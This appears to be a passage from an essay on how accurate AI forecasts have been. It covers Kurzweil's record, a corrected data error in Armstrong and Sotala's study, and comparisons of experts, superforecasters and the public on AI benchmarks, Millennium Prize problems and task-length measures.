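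Kurzweil's own assessments were very different. He commissioned two reviews of his record, which counted 102 of 108 predictions (94%) and 127 of 147 (86%) as correct. He added that even the incorrect predictions "were not all wrong".

Armstrong and colleagues considered 42% impressive because many of the predictions were specific, such as the one that people would combine spare computers on the internet into virtual supercomputers with the hardware capacity of a human brain. But a percentage of correct predictions means little without a baseline. A forecaster can score 95% by predicting near-certain events, and 20% would be remarkable for events that everyone else had thought impossible. Nobody asked other people in 1999 how likely they thought Kurzweil's predictions were. He also gave no probabilities, so his calibration cannot be measured.

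The gap between 42% and Kurzweil's own figures suggests that he counted most of his misses as hits, which would have kept him from learning from them. He had the kind of feedback that Kahneman and Klein considered necessary for skill, but apparently didn't use it well. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that his model, in which computing continues to improve exponentially, deserved more trust than his judgement.

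### The study that misread a column

In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala compared experts with non-experts as groups. They used 257 predictions from 1950 to 2012, which Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had gathered online for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation concerned with the risks of AI. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI.

The predicted dates varied widely. Excluding dates after 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts and 27 years for non-experts. More than a third of all predictions put AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and this held equally for experts, non-experts and predictions whose date had already passed. Armstrong and Sotala found no evidence that expert and non-expert predictions differed. This fitted well with Shanteau's work, which suggested that expertise would be of little use for predicting when AI would arrive.

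But the comparison was wrong. Katja Grace, who later led the large surveys of AI researchers, explained the mistake in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016). The public spreadsheet had columns for how each person had reached their prediction, such as "causal model", "outside view" and "expert authority", but no column for whether the person was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently taken "expert authority" to mean that the person was an expert. The label appeared on 62 predictions and was missing from 33, exactly the numbers of experts and non-experts they reported. Armstrong and Sotala both agreed that this was probably what had happened.

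The label "expert authority" seems to have meant that a prediction came from an expert who relied on intuition without giving further reasons, or from someone else who relied on experts. An AI researcher who supported a date with a model therefore counted as a non-expert. Kurzweil, the roboticist Hans Moravec and three others were in both groups because they made one prediction with the label and another without it. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter was among the non-experts, and the journalist Brad Darrach was among the experts.

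Even with the right labels, the original figures couldn't have shown that the groups gave similar dates, because a standard deviation measures only how spread out the dates are. If experts' dates centred on 2030 and other people's on 2060, both sets could still have a standard deviation of 26 years.

Grace didn't have time to reclassify all 95 predictions, but her organisation had already sorted an edited version of the data into four groups. Armstrong then calculated how far in the future each group had predicted AI.

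| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups now look quite different. The biggest surprise is how much AGI researchers disagree with other AI researchers, since both would normally count as experts. AGI researchers' forecasts were closer to those of futurists. This may be another case of selection, because people who expect AGI soon have more reason to work on it. Armstrong also warned that the data were "incredibly sparse".

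The regrouped figures also don't show who was more accurate. If AGI arrives in the next few years, people who said in 2005 that it was about twenty years away will have been right. But people gave the same answer decades earlier and were wrong, and a group that always says "about twenty years" must eventually be correct. The correction removes the evidence that experts and non-experts are alike, but it doesn't show that experts are better. It also doesn't affect Armstrong and Sotala's other main finding, that predicted dates vary enormously.

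Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh repeated the mistaken result in their 2014 paper, and Grace did not publish her correction until two years later. She could find the error only because Armstrong and Sotala had published their data.

### Experts and superforecasters in the XPT

The XPT allows a fairer comparison, because experts and superforecasters gave probabilities for the same events in advance. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute reported the probabilities that each group had given in 2022 to what then happened in AI:

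| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in dozens of subjects | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long passages of text | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
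| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups were surprised, but superforecasters more so. On each of the four questions, experts had given the actual result two to four times as much probability as superforecasters had. Knowledge of the subject seems to have clearly helped, but the evidence is weaker than four questions might suggest, because all four results had the same cause. Language models improved rapidly, and anyone who underestimated that improvement was likely to be wrong about all four.

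Across all 38 questions, the experts had no such advantage. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. One reason is that experts did worse on some of the climate questions. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines removed 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000.

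In both subjects, experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for hydrogen. AI experts may have known something that superforecasters didn't, or people who devote their careers to a technology may tend to expect a lot from it. We can't separate these explanations using the XPT, because none of the AI results in the table was a disappointment.

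Expertise and forecasting skill both helped. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. Yet individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. These rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, but assuming no change would have been useless for AI benchmarks.

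Combining forecasts improved accuracy more than choosing between the two groups of forecasters. The participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. Weak evidence suggested that the median beat a forecast of no change, but it did not beat a forecast that extended the trend.

The institute had also hoped to learn whose views on human extinction to trust. It divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 short-range questions and compared the groups' estimates of the long-range risks. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, so the more accurate forecasters were about as worried about 2100 as the less accurate ones. More questions will be resolved in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance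 and experts 9%.

### The Millennium Prize forecast

In its second survey, LEAP asked about a much harder kind of mathematics. The survey ran from 18 August to 15 September 2025 and drew answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025). Experts gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027. The median forecast for the end of 2030 was about 20% for both experts and superforecasters.

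AI produced the Navier–Stokes result on 8 September 2026, a year after the forecast, and the Riemann proof ten weeks later. The experts had given it a one-in-ten chance of producing one such result by the end of 2027.

Even so, the question could still resolve as "No". Under Murphy and colleagues' rules, a "Yes" requires credible reports from the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, that AI has found a solution or that humans have found one with substantial help from AI. Help counts as substantial if most of a five-specialist panel agree that the AI's part was original and important, and that the solution probably couldn't have been found without it. The deadline for these reports is 31 December 2027.

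The Clay Mathematics Institute has been careful. Its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) said that the problem had "apparently been settled" and described the institute's evaluation as deliberately unhurried. On 4 December, its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) called the announcement of a formally verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis a moment of "enormous historic significance". But the institute expected that reaching a rigorous human understanding of the proof would be arduous, and it awarded no prize.

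The result may depend on what counts as a report that a solution "has been found". A public statement from the institute could be enough. If the organisers wait for a prize, the answer for 2027 is almost certainly "No", because the rules require a solution to have been published for at least two years and generally accepted. A solution first published in September 2026 couldn't qualify before September 2028. The process took seven years for the Poincaré conjecture, the one problem solved earlier.

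Dan Mayland, the superforecaster who explained his ride-hailing forecast, found the two-year rule when he checked the small print. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that he therefore gave 2027 only a 2% chance and was pleased to have found a detail that would help his score. If he is right about the rule, his forecast may well succeed because he read the rules carefully, but anyone who later saw only the scores might credit people who gave low probabilities with understanding mathematics or AI.

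Mayland's forecast for 2030 was 40%, about twice the median of either group. The biggest influence on it was an early 2025 statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company might be a year and a half away from solving one of the problems. Mayland had to decide whether this was hype, and he took it fairly seriously. A rival company produced a solution within about two months of the date Hassabis had suggested. Hassabis was an interested party, but he had access to unreleased systems, and his statement was better information than the panel's median.

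Forecasters outside the panel did somewhat better on a different question. In *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*, isinlor (2020) asked Metaculus users whether AI would solve the next problem, whenever that happened. The forecast of 230 users was at one point 38%. It's easier to give this a high probability, because a forecaster can expect AI to solve the next problem without expecting it to happen soon.

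### Test scores and the length of tasks

LEAP's experts also underestimated progress on a programming test, and this time the error was clear within weeks. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, they forecast the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro. Their median forecast was 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

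A reader pointed out that this set contained only 15 problems. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five. These details make the improvement look less dramatic, since each extra problem adds almost seven percentage points. But the survey question was about the best score by a single model, and on that measure the experts' five-year forecast had already come true.

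Forecasts of METR's time horizon have been closer. METR measures the length of software task that a model can complete, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. The 80% time horizon is the length at which the model succeeds four times out of five. When LEAP's eighth survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how high it would be by the end of the year:

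| | Longest 80% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Public's forecast for the end of 2026 | 3 hours |
| Experts' forecast | 3.4 hours |
| Superforecasters' forecast | 3.5 hours |
| METR's measurement on 8 May 2026 | 3.1 hours |

The May measurement, of a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, was already above the public's forecast for the end of December. It came before the survey closed, so a few panellists may have seen it. Companies have since released more capable models, including GPT-6 Astra, and the figure will probably be above all three forecasts by then. Forecasters would again have underestimated progress, though perhaps by less than in mathematics.

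The panel's longer forecasts are a better test. The median expert expected the record to reach eight hours by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. The experts' medians imply that progress would suddenly become about five times slower, because growing from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 means doubling about every seven months, while growing from 3.4 to eight hours over the following four years means doubling only about every three years. Individual experts may not have believed this, since the median for each question can come from a different person. Some may have expected a sharp slowdown, and others may have answered the second question without comparing it with the first.

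Among panellists who took both the first and the eighth survey, superforecasters raised their estimate of AI's impact by 2040 by 0.39 on a ten-level scale, and experts raised theirs by 0.20. The superforecasters had started lower, so the gap roughly halved in nine months. Forecasters who respond to evidence should behave like this, but nobody can score these answers, because the organisers decided in advance that the question was too subjective to resolve.

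### When AI would match the superforecasters

Superforecasters had the relevant domain knowledge for one question in LEAP's fifth survey: when would an AI beat their score on ForecastBench? ForecastBench compares the forecasts of AI systems with those of people. Superforecasters expected an AI to beat their score by 2028, experts by 2030 and the public by 2033. Good Judgment, the company that supplies the superforecasters, objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) to descriptions of them as "bullish" on AI.

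In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on this test (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). Parity here means the difference is too small to distinguish from chance, so AI hasn't clearly beaten the superforecasters yet. Still, all three dates now look late, and the people who knew most about forecasting were the closest.

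De Neufville had written a year earlier that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. He has since changed his mind. He works with a company that makes AI forecasters, so he has an interest in their success, but others agree with him. Alexander writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that specialised systems now equal or beat the best humans at traditional questions. He thinks the next task is to find out how well they do on other kinds, such as conditional forecasts, which many disputes about AI depend on.

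### Forecasts that were too optimistic

Nearly all the errors so far are underestimates of what AI would be able to do. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared a year and a half of forecasts with events and found the same. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were the main group to expect too much. Todd estimates that what they promised within six months usually took six to 18 months.

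Todd had argued in March 2025 that AGI had a significant chance of arriving by 2030, so this result fits the view he already held, although he also judged his own forecasts too slow. If he is right, the people with the strongest financial reasons to exaggerate were among the most accurate. Over a few months, their knowledge of unreleased systems could easily outweigh that bias.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists 11 prominent predictions, five of which it considered settled by September. It counted one success, gold at the mathematics olympiad in 2025. The four failures were Hinton's prediction about radiologists, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Anthropic head Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025.

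The site is anonymous and deliberately collects the loudest claims, so we can't conclude from it that four out of five such predictions fail. Some of the predictions it counts as failures were partly right. AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, so Amodei seems to have been wrong mainly about the date. Whether Altman was right depends on what it means for software to "join the workforce". Hinton's prediction about a whole profession is the clearest failure.

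Forecasters seem to underestimate what AI can do, but there is still little evidence on whether they overestimate how fast people will use it, because most precise forecasts of AI adoption and economic effects are for dates that haven't arrived. The growth forecasts of the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues run to 2029. LEAP's ride-hailing forecasts are for 2027 and for 2030, when the median expert expected self-driving cars to provide 20% of US trips. Outside AI, the XPT's climate questions fit the idea that forecasters overestimate the speed of adoption, since cheap hydrogen and carbon capture both depend on building physical things.

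Some of these forecasts will be hard to score even then. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US working hours by 2030, nine times the 2% starting figure given in the survey. A later version of the same research put the starting figure between 1.6% and 6.6%, and 18% is little more than four times the midpoint of 4.1%. An expert who reasoned from the growth rate might have given a much higher number if the survey had shown the newer estimate.

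Only later data can show whether experts also underestimated private investment in AI. The median expert expected it to reach $260 billion worldwide in 2030, up from $130 billion in 2024. Amazon's planned capital spending for 2026 alone comes close to the 2030 forecast, but the two figures may not be comparable. The experts were forecasting a data series that counts mainly certain private deals and may leave out what listed companies spend on their own data centres.
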